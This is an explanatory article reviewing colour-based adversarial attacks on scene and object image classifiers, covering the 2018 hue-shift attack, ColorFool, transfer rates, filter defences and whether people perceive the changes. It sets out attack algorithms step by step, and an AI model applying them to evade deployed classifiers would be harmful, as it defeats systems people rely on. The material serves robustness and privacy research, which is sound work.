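# Colour-based adversarial examples for scene and object classifiers, and how visible they are to people

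## Scene classifiers, colour statistics and adversarial examples

A colour-based adversarial example is an image whose colours someone has changed, without changing the shapes, so that an image classifier gives it a wrong label although people would still give it the original one. In a photo of a hotel room, for example, the curtains turn from beige to green and the classifier's label changes. Researchers have built such attacks since at least 2018, mostly against networks that name objects and less often against networks that name places, and have usually presented the altered images as natural-looking or imperceptible. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, a study with 346 participants, showed images from three colour attacks to people who were looking for modifications, and none of the three attacks passed as unmodified.

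### Scene classification and Places365

An image classifier, today usually a neural network, uses a picture's pixel values to score each label on a fixed list, then returns the label with the highest score. Object classifiers label the main object in the picture, and many are trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by object. Scene classifiers label the place, such as a bedroom, beach or hospital ward.

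Scene classifiers need their own training pictures, and Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016), in *Places*, assembled what was then the largest collection. They took their list of places from an older dataset, SUN, whose makers had gathered English terms that complete a phrase such as "I am in a place". They combined each place name with 696 common adjectives (messy, sunny, desolate) in image searches, which returned about 60 million pictures. Paid online workers, taking one category at a time, judged whether each picture showed it. A second check removed 25.4% of the accepted pictures. Some categories were still easily confused, such as pond and lake or operating room and hospital room, so for 53 such pairs the workers chose between the two names or rejected both. The finished database holds 10,624,928 images in 434 categories. Places365 is the subset covering the 365 categories with the most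 images, and its standard version has 1,803,460 training images.

The best network that Zhou and colleagues trained on Places365 in 2016 ranked the correct label first for 55.19% of the test images and in its top five for 85.01%. Part of the shortfall comes from the labels. One photograph labelled "lagoon" was classified as "balcony interior", with "beach house" close behind. Zhou and colleagues point out that such answers are often not wrong, because several names fit the same place.

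An attack that changes a classifier's prediction from "lagoon" to "beach house" has not clearly made it wrong, which matters when counting successful attacks. An attack's success rate is, broadly, the share of attacked images on which the prediction changes, but papers differ in the details. *ColorFool* (Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) attacks scene classifiers by recolouring parts of the image, and compares the new prediction with the classifier's prediction for the unaltered image, whether or not that was correct. Fazlija and colleagues use a stricter definition, which includes only images that have exactly one correct label, and only if the classifier predicted that label before the attack.

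### What colour reveals about a place

People use the typical colours of scenes, such as green forests, blue coasts and yellow deserts, to recognise them. *Category systems for real-world scenes* (Anderson, Graf and colleagues, 2021), a review of research on human vision, reports that people take longer to categorise an oddly coloured scene, such as a beach with a yellow sky and blue sand. The delay appears even when the boundaries between the colours are in their normal places, so colour does more than help people separate sand from sky. Artificial lighting tends to make rooms yellower or browner than outdoor views, and computer models can tell indoor from outdoor pictures by colour. Colour may distinguish a meadow from a street but be of little help in telling a field from a forest.

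*A view not to be missed* adds indirect evidence from response times. At an exposure of 67 milliseconds, content that did not fit the scene affected people's response times more in natural scenes than in built ones, but this difference did not appear with colour pictures. The paper's interpretation is that people partly used colour as a shortcut to the category.

A classifier could exploit the same regularities with crude measurements. Colour statistics summarise an image's colours without recording where each colour lies. Examples are the mean of each colour channel and a histogram that counts the pixels of each colour. Randomly shuffling the pixels of a beach photograph would make the beach unrecognisable but leave these statistics unchanged. Experiments are needed to determine how much trained networks depend on such information. Attackers also have to consider how people respond to colour.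 Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues list sky, vegetation, water and people as the regions where an unusual colour would catch a viewer's eye, and the first three are also the regions whose colour is most informative about an outdoor scene.

### Adversarial examples and the attacks that produce them

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example broadly, as any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Research on images mostly uses the term more narrowly, for an altered image that a model mislabels but people would still give its original label. Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to the phenomenon in 2013, when they showed that a tiny change to an image's pixel values could change the label that a leading object classifier gave it.

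An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels is a list of 150,528 numbers, and an attack adds some amount, possibly zero, to each of them. A norm combines these amounts into a single measure of size. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change, the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the L0 norm is the count of numbers that changed. A norm-bounded attack keeps one of these norms under a fixed limit, and that limit defines what "tiny" means in this work.

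The Basic Iterative Method is a typical attack. For every pixel value, it calculates whether an increase or a decrease would make the classifier's current label less likely, then moves the value a small step in that direction. If a value is now further from the original than the limit allows, the method moves it back to the limit. It repeats these steps until the label changes or it reaches the maximum number of repetitions.

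Turning the curtains green breaks any tight limit of this sort, because thousands of pixels change by a large amount. An unrestricted attack accepts that. It sets no limit on pixel change and aims instead to keep the image's meaning and natural look. Researchers disagree about how much weight the natural look should carry:

- Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any picture at all of a bird or a bicycle. An attack won if every human judge agreed on the label and the model confidently gave the other one. Whether the picture looked altered played no part in that rule.
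- *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) describes the attacker's changes as large and visible, and asks only that they leave people's reading of the image intact.
- Fazlija and colleagues demand more. In their definition people must give the altered image its original label, and must also rate it, on average, as hardly more modified than a real one.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's architecture. The Basic Iterative Method is white-box because it needs the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to each pixel. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, either the scores for each label or, in the harder case, just the final label. The attacker submits altered images, looks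 at the outputs and tries again. Recent methods often need fewer than 1,000 tries. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues use black-box attacks.

An attacker who cannot query the target classifier has to rely on transfer, where an adversarial image made for one classifier also fools another. The attacker usually trains a substitute model, uses full access to it to make adversarial images, and sends them to the target. NIST cites evidence that this works because different models learn partly overlapping boundaries between categories.

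The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and trains the model on them with their correct labels. This takes a lot of computation and usually reduces accuracy somewhat on unaltered images. Its protection is also narrow. Brown and colleagues note that a model that withstands small changes to every pixel can still fail when someone slightly rotates the picture. Colour attacks exploit the same gap, because training against small pixel changes doesn't include large colour changes, such as turning a beige curtain green.

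### RGB, HSV and Lab

Screens and image files describe a colour by the intensities of red, green and blue, each usually between 0 and 255. A fairly strong orange is (217, 118, 33). This format is convenient for machines, but it makes it awkward for people to change one aspect of a colour at a time. More light on an orange wall raises all three numbers, and making the orange paler but no brighter requires lowering the red and raising the green and blue by different amounts.

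HSV converts the same three numbers into hue, saturation and value. Hue is an angle on a colour wheel, with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. Value is the largest of the three intensities. Saturation is the difference between the largest and smallest intensities, divided by the largest. The orange above has a hue of about 28°, and its saturation and value are both 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. These formulas don't model human vision, although the names suggest they do. Pure blue and white both have a value of 1, but blue has only around a tenth of white's luminance. Changing a region's hue while keeping its value fixed can therefore make it look much darker or lighter.

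The International Commission on Illumination defined Lab, in full CIELAB, in 1976 to follow perception more closely. L is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The a axis runs from green to red and the b axis from blue to yellow. In common software both range from −128 to 127, and grey is zero on both. The designers wanted equal distances to correspond to equal perceived differences, but the ordinary distance √(ΔL² + Δa² + Δb²) between two colours only roughly measures how different they look. Lab lets an attacker change a and b while holding lightness fixed, which HSV does not.

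### An illustration: a classifier that only averages colour

The following model is invented, and far simpler than any real network. It separates indoor from outdoor pictures by a linear score computed from A, the mean of the a values over all pixels, and B, the mean of the b values:

score = 0.2 × A + 0.5 × B − 4

A positive score means "indoor", which fits the yellowish light of rooms, since yellow is at the positive end of b. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels with A = 4 and B = 10 has a score of 0.8 + 5 − 4 = 1.8, so the model classifies it as "indoor".

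Subtracting 6 from the b value of every pixel shifts the whole image uniformly towards blue. If no value is clipped at the end of the scale, the mean falls by exactly 6, the score drops to −1.2, and the classifier's output changes to "outdoor".

If each pixel's b value instead moves independently and at random, with mean zero and standard deviation 6, the movements nearly cancel. The standard deviation of the mean is that of a single pixel divided by the square root of the number of pixels. For 50,176 pixels, this is 6/224, or about 0.03, so the score typically moves by little more than 0.01. Flipping the answer would require the mean to move by 3.6, about 134 times its standard deviation, which will not happen by chance.

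If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 6, the random change is as large as the uniform shift by every norm defined above, because both change every pixel by 6. But the uniform shift changes the mean about 224 times as much. A model that averages colour is therefore sensitive to uniform shifts and barely affected by noise of the same size. The Basic Iterative Method, applied to the b values, would produce the uniform shift automatically, because every pixel affects this score equally and in the same direction.

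A model that measured the average difference in b between neighbouring pixels, a crude gauge of texture, would have the opposite weakness. On an image of a plain wall, the uniform shift would leave this average at 0. The coin-toss noise would raise it to about 6, because neighbouring pixels would then differ by 12 half the time.

### Four senses of "hard to perceive"

None of this arithmetic settles whether a person would see the blue shift or the noise, and "see" itself covers several different things.

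A change is below threshold if people cannot see it even when they compare the changed image with the original. The perturbations of Szegedy and colleagues were typically below threshold. Gilmer and colleagues call such a change "indistinguishable" because the word implies a comparison with the original.

Other changes are visible but go unnoticed when nothing directs people to look at them. For example, someone searching hotel photographs for a familiar face may well miss that the curtains have turned from beige to green between one look and the next. She may then spot the change at once when a friend asks about the curtains.

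A natural-looking image does not seem altered when seen alone. Green curtains are ordinary, so a viewer has no reason to suspect that they were originally beige, even if the difference is obvious side by side. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues use "unnoticeable" in roughly this sense, for perturbations that preserve the objects' shape and arrangement and keep the colours natural-looking. Fazlija and colleagues also test for this property, which they call "imperceptibility".

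The weakest claim is that a change is label-preserving, meaning that people still give the image the same label whether or not they notice the change. For example, people would still label a beach as a beach if its sky were turned purple. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and crops or re-films it to escape automatic detection, which viewers notice but don't mind. Even this claim can fail for scenes, because colour helps people identify a place, and desert dunes turned white might pass for snow.

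An altered image can keep its label, look natural or hide the change from viewers, and evidence for one of these properties is not evidence for another, though papers often conflate them. NIST writes that adversarial images are often designed to be imperceptible, but its explanation, that the change must be small enough for a human to recognise the image correctly, describes only label preservation. Even if a hundred raters all answer "beach", the purple sky may still look unnatural to them. People who accept the green curtains in a single photograph might still notice the change beside the original, and people who missed it while thinking of something else might well find it when asked to search. Even an imperceptible change does not guarantee a natural look, because the original may already look odd. Fazlija and colleagues found this problem in ImageNet, whose older photographs have low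 resolution and uneven lighting that can look strange to viewers today, so they compare altered images with real ones from the same collection.

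## Shifting the hue and saturation of a whole image

The researchers who built the first colour attack had started with photographic negatives. A negative swaps light and dark by changing every intensity x in each channel to 1 − x, on a scale from 0 to 1. Outlines stay in place, and people can usually still name the object. In *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) trained convolutional networks on ordinary pictures and tested them on negatives. Convolutional networks pass small learned filters over the picture, as most image classifiers did at the time. Ten people also took the traffic-sign part of the test.

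| Test pictures | Who classified them | Correct on ordinary pictures | Correct on negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Network | 99.21% | 34.65% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | Network, deepest version | 84.01% | 47.88% |
| German traffic signs, colour | Network | 98.54% | 12.66% |
| German traffic signs, grey | Network | 98.12% | 12.29% |
| German traffic signs, colour | People | 98.48% | 97.31% |
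| German traffic signs, grey | People | 98.00% | 96.41% |

Random guessing on the signs would score about 3.76%. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that variety in the training pictures explains the differences between datasets. Birds in CIFAR-10 come in many colours, so a network learns to rely somewhat less on colour, while pictures of any one traffic sign are nearly alike. This remains a conjecture, because the datasets also differ in other ways.

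The results for grey signs make it harder to attribute the network's errors to colour. Grey signs have no hue to change, yet the network did as badly on their negatives as on those of coloured signs, so reversing the brightness was enough to cause the errors.

The same paper introduced the term "semantic adversarial examples" for transformed pictures that people still recognise but a model does not. It states that the change may be large, whereas ordinary adversarial perturbations must stay small to escape notice. It claims only that the change preserves the label, and the test with people supports that claim for traffic signs. The participants did not know that the set contained negatives, but they had a chart of the possible signs to match against, which makes the task easier than naming a picture without one.

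A follow-up paper, *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues, 2018), showed that the failure is not built into such networks. A small network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures scored 38.7% on negatives, while the same design trained on both ordinary pictures and negatives scored 78.5%. Training with negatives of only nine classes raised accuracy on negatives of the tenth to 75.8% in a network with batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs to each layer. Accuracy was only 15.6% without batch normalisation.

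The researchers then gave every negative in the training set the label of the next class in the list, so a negative of a car was labelled as a bird. The network learned this too, classifying 75.4% of ordinary pictures correctly and giving 75.7% of negatives their false label. A convolutional network can evidently learn either to ignore such a change or to base its answer on it, depending on the training data.

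### The 2018 attack

A negative is a poor tool for an attacker because there is only one per picture. If the classifier happens to get it right, there is nothing left to adjust. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a recolouring that has two adjustable numbers, a hue shift and a saturation shift. Fazlija and colleagues call the result the first unrestricted attack based on colour. It works as follows:

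1. Convert the picture to HSV, with hue, saturation and value all on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a third of the hue scale is 120°.
2. Draw one random hue shift, with every angle on the colour wheel equally likely, and add it to the hue of every pixel. Hues that pass 1 wrap round to 0.
3. Draw one random saturation shift between −i/N and i/N, where i is the number of trials already made and N is the maximum number of trials. Add it to the saturation of every pixel, and cut off anything below 0 or above 1.
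4. Leave value as it was and give the recoloured picture to the classifier.
5. Stop if the label differs from the one for the unaltered picture. Otherwise return to step 2 with fresh draws, until N trials have failed.

Hosseini and Poovendran set N to 1,000. Their attack works in the harder black-box setting, where the attacker sees only the classifier's final label. It applies the same hue shift and the same saturation shift to every pixel, because shifting each pixel separately at random would cover the picture in visible noise.

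The saturation range in step 3 starts at zero and widens only as trials fail, because large saturation shifts make a picture nearly grey or garish. The first trial therefore changes only the hue. The search keeps the first success it finds, which may not have the smallest saturation shift. The hue shift is unrestricted from the start, with all angles equally likely, so half of the draws move every hue by more than 90°, a quarter of the way round the colour wheel.

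### One pixel

An orange-brown pixel with RGB values (200, 100, 50) has a largest intensity of 200 and a smallest of 50, so its saturation is 150/200 = 0.75. When red is the largest channel and blue the smallest, hue is 60° × (green − blue) / (largest − smallest), which here is 60° × 50/150 = 20°. A shift of 120° gives a hue of 140°, and the pixel becomes (50, 200, 100), a green. The same three intensities are now in different channels, and the largest is still 200, so value is unchanged.

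Apparent brightness has. Luma, a rough measure of brightness from video engineering, weights the channels by how much each contributes to perceived lightness:

luma = 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue

The orange-brown pixel has a luma of 59.8 + 58.7 + 5.7, or about 124. The green one has a luma of 15.0 + 117.4 + 11.4, or about 144. A shift of 240° would give the violet (100, 50, 200), with a luma of 82. Changing the saturation also changes the luma. Removing all saturation turns the original pixel into the light grey (200, 200, 200), with a luma of 200.

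A grey pixel (130, 130, 130) has no hue, so a hue shift leaves it unchanged, with a luma of 130. It is lighter than the orange-brown pixel before the 120° shift and darker than it afterwards. Hosseini and Poovendran treat value as the part of the picture that holds the object's structure, separate from its colour. This separation is only approximate, because a hue shift can weaken, strengthen or reverse the light-and-dark edges that a viewer or a network uses to find shapes. Changes in brightness may therefore cause some of the accuracy loss in their attack. The grey traffic signs had already shown that networks are sensitive to brightness, but Hosseini and Poovendran's experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of colour.

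### Results on CIFAR-10

The main target was VGG16, a convolutional network design from 2014, and the pictures came from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as airplane, bird, cat and truck. VGG16 labelled 93.6% of the ordinary test pictures correctly and 5.7% of the attacked ones. If it had also labelled that 5.7% correctly before the attack, the attack succeeded on about 94% of the pictures it originally got right.

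This result comes from a search, and a single random recolouring is much less effective. The first trial, which changed only the hue, fooled the network on a little over 14% of the pictures. The remaining successes came from trying up to 999 more recolourings of each picture and keeping any that worked.

Hosseini and Poovendran also tried a targeted version, in which the attacker picks the wrong label in advance. It succeeded in 35.4% of attempts on correctly classified pictures. Each picture has nine wrong labels, so the attacker could reach about three of them on average, which is a lot for a search over two numbers.

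The paper tests two defences. The first is a network that Madry and colleagues had adversarially trained against small pixel changes, which was then the strongest known against ordinary adversarial examples. Under attack, its accuracy fell from 87.3% to 8.4%, hardly better than the undefended network. The second is VGG16 retrained on a mixture of ordinary and randomly colour-shifted pictures. Its accuracy under attack rose to 69.1%, but its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 93.6% to 89.9%. Hosseini and Poovendran warn that a network trained on colour shifts may have learned to handle colour shifts and nothing more general.

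### Later tests on larger pictures and newer networks

These numbers come from 2018 networks tested on 32-by-32-pixel images. Tests on ImageNet have since found smaller losses in accuracy, though none repeats the original search exactly.

In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) used a white-box attack that searched for harmful hue shifts with ten gradient steps per picture. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional network, fell from 76.1% to 50.9%, and to 45.8% when the attack could also adjust saturation. Both figures are far above 5.7%. The larger dataset may be one reason, but the search method may be another, because ten steps from one starting angle can miss a narrow range of bad hues that a thousand random draws would probably hit. In the same test, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fell from 62.4% to 38.1% under hue shifts alone,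 so it lost a larger share of its correct answers than the ordinary network.

Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, used no search. They rotated the hue of whole ImageNet pictures in steps of 36° and averaged each network's accuracy over the ten angles, including the unrotated one. An ordinary ResNet-34's accuracy fell from 73.9% on unaltered pictures to an average of 61.8%. The adversarially trained version fell from 66.0% to 50.6%, the largest drop among the nine models they compared. They suggest that adversarial training discourages a network from using fine texture and may make it rely more on colour. That would explain why this defence seems to make hue shifts more damaging, although they did not test the explanation directly.

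Larger models are generally harder to fool. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models against six kinds of black-box attack, including simple colour changes. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a drop of about 13 percentage points in the attack success rate, which is the share of initially correctly labelled pictures that a model mislabels after the attack. The most resistant model, DINOv2-G, had an average rate of 10.3%. But these averages combine colour changes with geometric masks and artistic renditions, and they don't show how such models would fare against a thousand attempts to find a hue that fools them.

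### Do people recognise objects by shape alone?

Hosseini and Poovendran justify their attack by the "shape bias" of human vision. They argue that people categorise objects by shape rather than colour, so a recoloured object keeps its label and a good classifier should give it the same one. They support this with a 1988 paper by Landau, Smith and Jones on early word learning. As their introduction describes it, that paper's finding concerns how people name new things, and it compares shape with size and texture. They add colour only when they restate the finding later in the paper. Extending the finding from texture to colour is plausible but needs separate evidence.

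Experiments on colour and recognition support part of the argument. *Coding of Visual Object Features and Feature Conjunctions in the Human Brain* describes earlier work in which people took longer to recognise an object with a typical colour, such as a banana, when its hue was atypical, such as purple, and its shape was unchanged. People still recognised the object, as label preservation requires. However, *Is “sky” bluer than “grass” is green?* reports that people are both faster and more accurate when colours are typical, so some labels must be lost. *Square bananas, blue horses* cites a meta-analysis of 35 experiments in which colour helped recognition, mostly for objects with a typical colour but to some degree for others.

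Colour shifts can look natural in CIFAR-10 images because cars, trucks, cats and birds come in many colours. People's slower responses to beaches with yellow skies suggest that such shifts are more noticeable in scenes. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues later ran the same attack on scene photographs.

The change is still noticeable. According to *Stored object knowledge and the production of referring expressions*, atypically coloured objects stand out and probably attract attention. A viewer may label the purple banana correctly and also look at it first. The 2017 account of how people read negative traffic signs assumes that they notice the colour information is gone and use the shape instead.

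Hosseini and Poovendran nonetheless write that in their images "the perturbation is not visible", by which they mean that the image is smooth and looks natural. The images are smooth because a uniform shift adds no speckle, but whether they look natural depends on what is in the picture. A shift of 120° turns a blue car red, which is a plausible colour for a car, but it also turns the grass beside it blue. Any object with a typical colour can reveal the recolouring, and the method cannot exclude such objects from the shift. Neutral areas can change colour too. Image software usually assigns grey a hue of 0, so raising the saturation by 0.2 along with the 120° shift turns the grey pixel (130, 130, 130) into the greenish (104, 130, 104).

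Hosseini and Poovendran supported the claim with sample images and did not test it on people. Fazlija and colleagues later tested the attack on people who were looking for modifications, and it was one of the three colour attacks whose images did not pass as unmodified.

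## ColorFool: recolouring regions to fool scene classifiers

Hosseini and Poovendran's attack shifts the hue of every pixel by the same amount, so blue grass or a green face can show people that the picture was altered. ColorFool, which Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues published in 2019, is designed to avoid this by first identifying what each part of the picture shows. It leaves people unchanged, limits the colours of plants, water and sky, and recolours everything else freely. The researchers tested ColorFool on both object and scene classifiers, while the two earlier colour attacks they list targeted only object classifiers.

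### Why attack a scene classifier?

In the work that led to ColorFool, the attacker is someone who wants to share a photograph without a machine inferring where they took it, whereas research on adversarial examples usually treats the attacker as the threat. Li, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues (2019), in *Scene Privacy Protection*, point out that social networks routinely run classifiers on uploaded pictures, and that the results can feed user profiles for commercial or political advertising. Liu, Zhao and Larson (2019), in *Pixel Privacy 2019*, also worry about cybercasing, in which a burglar could estimate someone's movements from their photographs and plan a break-in.

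Liu, Zhao and Larson ran the Pixel Privacy task, a shared challenge at MediaEval, a benchmarking initiative for multimedia research. They introduced the first edition in *Pixel privacy* (2018). Participants had to alter photographs so that a classifier could no longer infer the place, while keeping the pictures' value to their owners. An altered picture could either show no obvious change or be visibly enhanced. The task therefore never strictly required changes to be hard to perceive, and a user might be happy with an obviously filtered picture as long as it looked good. Brugman, Wysokiński and Larson explored visible enhancement in *Exploring three views on image enhancement for Pixel Privacy* (2018).

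The organisers chose 60 privacy-sensitive categories from Places365. Some are places where people expect privacy or reveal something about their health or religion, such as bedrooms, bathrooms, hospital rooms and churches. Others, such as beaches, classrooms, pubs and airport terminals, show how someone spends their time. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues call this subset Private-Places365 and use 3,000 pictures from it, 50 per category.

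A changed label does not always protect anyone. Liu and colleagues note that if a bedroom is labelled a "closet", a criminal can still tell that the picture was taken at home. Li and colleagues add that nobody should be able to infer the right label from the wrong one. An attack that always targeted the classifier's least likely label caused aqueducts to be labelled as operating rooms 38% of the time, so anyone who knew the method could make a good guess at the true label. Li and colleagues' white-box attack picks its target at random from a set of unlikely labels, and no category received the same wrong label more than 6% of the time.

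ColorFool has no such safeguard, because it accepts the first wrong label it finds. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues ran it 500 times on each of 13 ImageNet photographs, and most runs on a given photograph ended with the same wrong label. They present this as stability. It could be a weakness for someone hiding a location, because the wrong label might reveal the right one, but they did not test this.

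### The algorithm

1. A segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to one of 150 types of region, divides the picture into people, vegetation, water, sky and everything else.
2. The attack converts the picture from RGB to Lab.
3. It draws a random shift in a and a random shift in b for each region, from the ranges in the table below. Lightness L gets no shift.
4. It multiplies the shifts by n/N, where n is the number of the current trial and N is the maximum number of trials.
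5. It adds the scaled shifts to the original colours, converts the picture back to RGB and cuts off any intensity outside the range from 0 to 255.
6. It gives the result to the classifier and stops if the label differs from the one for the unaltered picture. Otherwise it makes fresh draws for the next trial, until N trials have failed.

In the table, l and u are the lowest and highest values that the region has in the channel concerned.

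| Region | Shift in a | Shift in b | Colours allowed at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 0 | Original only |
| Vegetation | −128 − l to −u | −l to 127 − u | Between green and yellow |
| Water and sky | −128 − l to −u | −128 − l to −u | Between green and blue |
| Everything else | −127 to 128 | −127 to 128 | Any |

Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues say they based the limits on the colours people suggest for objects in grey pictures, but the limits are very loose. A plant's a values must stay at or below zero and its b values at or above zero, which allows every colour between green and yellow, from dull olive to fluorescent lime. The limits for sky are also set for daytime. If the a values of a sunset sky run from 10 to 30 and its b values from 20 to 50, the permitted shifts are −138 to −30 in a and −148 to −50 in b, so every permitted shift pushes the orange sky towards green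 and blue.

The formula for "everything else" uses one pair of shifts, with no region index, which suggests that walls, floor and furniture all get the same colour shift. A bedroom with no people, plants or view of the sky would then have a and b shifted uniformly over the whole picture, much like the invented classifier's blue shift in the first section. The semantic limits have no effect on such pictures, and many of the private categories are indoor scenes.

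The hue-shift attack limits only its saturation shifts in early trials, whereas ColorFool scales all its colour changes by n/N, so if an early trial fools the classifier, the colours have changed only slightly. ColorFool also avoids most of the accidental brightness changes that come with HSV. Some remain because many Lab colours lie outside the range a screen can display. For example, moving a mid-grey with a lightness of 50 to a = −128 gives a green outside that range, and if the software clips the RGB values, the resulting colour has a lightness of about 57.

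The attack only adds constants to regions, so it can work at a photograph's original size. Many other attacks produce an image at the classifier's input size, often 224 by 224 pixels, which is of little use to someone who wants to share the photograph.

### A hedge and a wall

Suppose a photograph shows a hedge in front of a house, and N is 1,000. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues give that value for their hue-shift comparison but don't give one for ColorFool.

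The hedge's a values run from −40 to −10, so the permitted shift in a is −88 (−128 + 40) to +10. At trial 100 the attack draws −60 and multiplies it by 100/1,000 to get −6. The hedge's a values now run from −46 to −16, which makes it slightly greener. If its b values run from 15 to 45, the permitted shift in b is −15 to +82, and a draw of +40 becomes +4.

In trial 100, the attack draws +90 in a and −50 in b for the wall and scales them by 0.1 to +9 and −5, a slight move towards purple. If the classifier's label stays the same, trial 101 starts again from the original picture with new draws, scaled by 0.101.

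At trial 1,000 the same draws would apply in full. The hedge's a values would run from −100 to −70, mostly beyond the greenest colour an ordinary screen can show, and the wall would be vivid purple. For the unrestricted regions, draws average about 64 in size, so a typical shift is about 6 at trial 100 and 64 at trial 1,000. The more trials it takes to fool a classifier, the more garish the picture becomes. How natural ColorFool's images look therefore depends on the classifier as well as on the semantic limits.

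### Success on the attacked classifier

Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues attacked three networks: ResNet50, the smaller ResNet18, and the older, less accurate AlexNet. The table gives results for images made against ResNet50, including images from their reimplementation of the hue-shift attack. The ResNet18 and AlexNet columns show how well the same images fooled those two networks.

| Test pictures | ResNet50's accuracy before the attack | Attack | Success on ResNet50 | Transfer to ResNet18 | Transfer to AlexNet |
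|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private-Places365 | 55.4% | ColorFool | 95.9% | 33.4% | 49.1% |
| | | Hue shift | 93.6% | 56.3% | 71.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.4% | ColorFool | 97.5% | 25.4% | 64.1% |
| | | Hue shift | 86.3% | 42.9% | 70.4% |
| ImageNet | 72.6% | ColorFool | 91.7% | 34.8% | 59.2% |
| | | Hue shift | 88.9% | 54.0% | 76.9% |

The success rates count any change of label, even on pictures that the classifier had already got wrong. ResNet50 misclassified 44.6% of the Private-Places365 pictures before any recolouring. Changing a wrong label protects no one and could even produce the right one, so Liu and colleagues restricted their 2019 test set to correctly classified pictures.

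The definition of success makes little difference for the direct attack. ColorFool failed to change 4.1% of ResNet50's labels on the scene pictures. Even if all of these unchanged labels were correct, the attack still changed (55.4 − 4.1)/55.4, or about 93%, of the correct labels.

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space*, report a much lower success rate on objects. With 500 trials per picture, ColorFool fooled Inception-V3, another ImageNet network, on 60.2% of 1,000 pictures. The network and possibly the number of trials differ from those in the original experiment, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they show that ColorFool's success rate isn't always above 90%. Zhao, Liu and Larson also found scenes easier to attack than objects with their own method. They suggest that scene classifiers are less confident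 in their top label because different places share many of the same features. ColorFool's direct success rates on ResNet50, 95.9% for scenes and 91.7% for ImageNet objects, loosely fit this explanation.

### Transfer to other classifiers

Someone uploading a holiday photograph cannot test hundreds of altered versions on a social network's private classifier. They would have to alter the photograph using a classifier they can run themselves and hope that the result also fools the social network's. For privacy, transfer rates therefore matter more than success rates against the classifier used to make the picture.

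On scenes, ColorFool's images changed 33.4% of ResNet18's labels and 49.1% of AlexNet's. These figures depend more on how success is defined, because ResNet18 was already wrong on 47.3% of the pictures before the attack and AlexNet on 53.4%. In principle, every transferred success could have been a change from one wrong label to another. That is unlikely, but classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, which makes those labels easier to change. ColorFool therefore probably protected correctly classified pictures less often than the published transfer rates suggest.

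Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues say that ColorFool transfers better than every other attack they compared except the hue shift. For scene classifiers, their results show this clearly only on AlexNet. A variant of the Basic Iterative Method designed for transfer changed only 18.6% of AlexNet's labels, but it changed 33.9% of ResNet18's, marginally more than ColorFool did.

AlexNet may simply be fragile. In Zhao and colleagues' test, images made to fool Inception-V3 changed 69.6% of AlexNet's labels, a higher share than of Inception-V3's own, but only 27.2% of VGG19's. Random recolouring of the same strength might change nearly as many of AlexNet's labels, and testing this would show how much of the effect is transfer. Transfer also depends on which network the images were made to fool. Scene images made against AlexNet changed only 17.1% of ResNet50's labels, possibly because AlexNet is fooled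 in early trials, when the colour shifts are still small.

The hue shift transferred much better than ColorFool on all three datasets. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues attribute this to its large colour changes over the whole picture, including the regions most informative to a classifier. But recolouring the sensitive regions is evidently not what makes the hue shift transfer. When the researchers ran ColorFool without its semantic limits, so that people, plants, water and sky could take any colour, transfer from ResNet50 barely improved, from 33.4% to 33.6% on ResNet18 and from 49.1% to 51.4% on AlexNet.

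The strength of the change is a more plausible explanation, since the hue shift can be extreme from the first trial. Brightness changes, which HSV allows and ColorFool mostly avoids, are another. The reimplementation used for comparison may also produce stronger and more lurid changes than the original attack because, according to the formula given, it draws a saturation shift between 0 and 1 on every trial instead of widening the range gradually.

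### Why the changes survive filters and JPEG

Filtering a picture before classifying it takes little computation and can defend against adversarial examples. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues tried three filters at several strengths: rounding the colours to fewer levels, replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours, and saving the picture as a JPEG. They reported each attack's success rate after the filter that worked best against it. The three colour attacks (the hue shift and ColorFool with and without semantic limits) still succeeded more than 60% of the time on every dataset and classifier. DeepFool, which searches for very small changes, and SparseFool, which changes very few pixels, did worst, and filtering restored the correct answer on about 70% of their images.

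They suggest that the explanation is spatial frequency, which is how rapidly a change varies across the picture. Norm-bounded attacks mostly produce high-frequency changes, which are fine patterns that differ from pixel to pixel. ColorFool's change is low-frequency because it adds the same amount to every pixel of a region, so the change varies only at the region's edges.

Each filter is hard on fine patterns and gentle on broad ones:

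- The median filter looks at a small neighbourhood, for example three pixels by three. If an attack has changed one pixel of a plain wall by 60, the other eight still have the original colour, so the median restores it. If the attack has shifted the whole wall by 60, all nine pixels have moved and so has their median.
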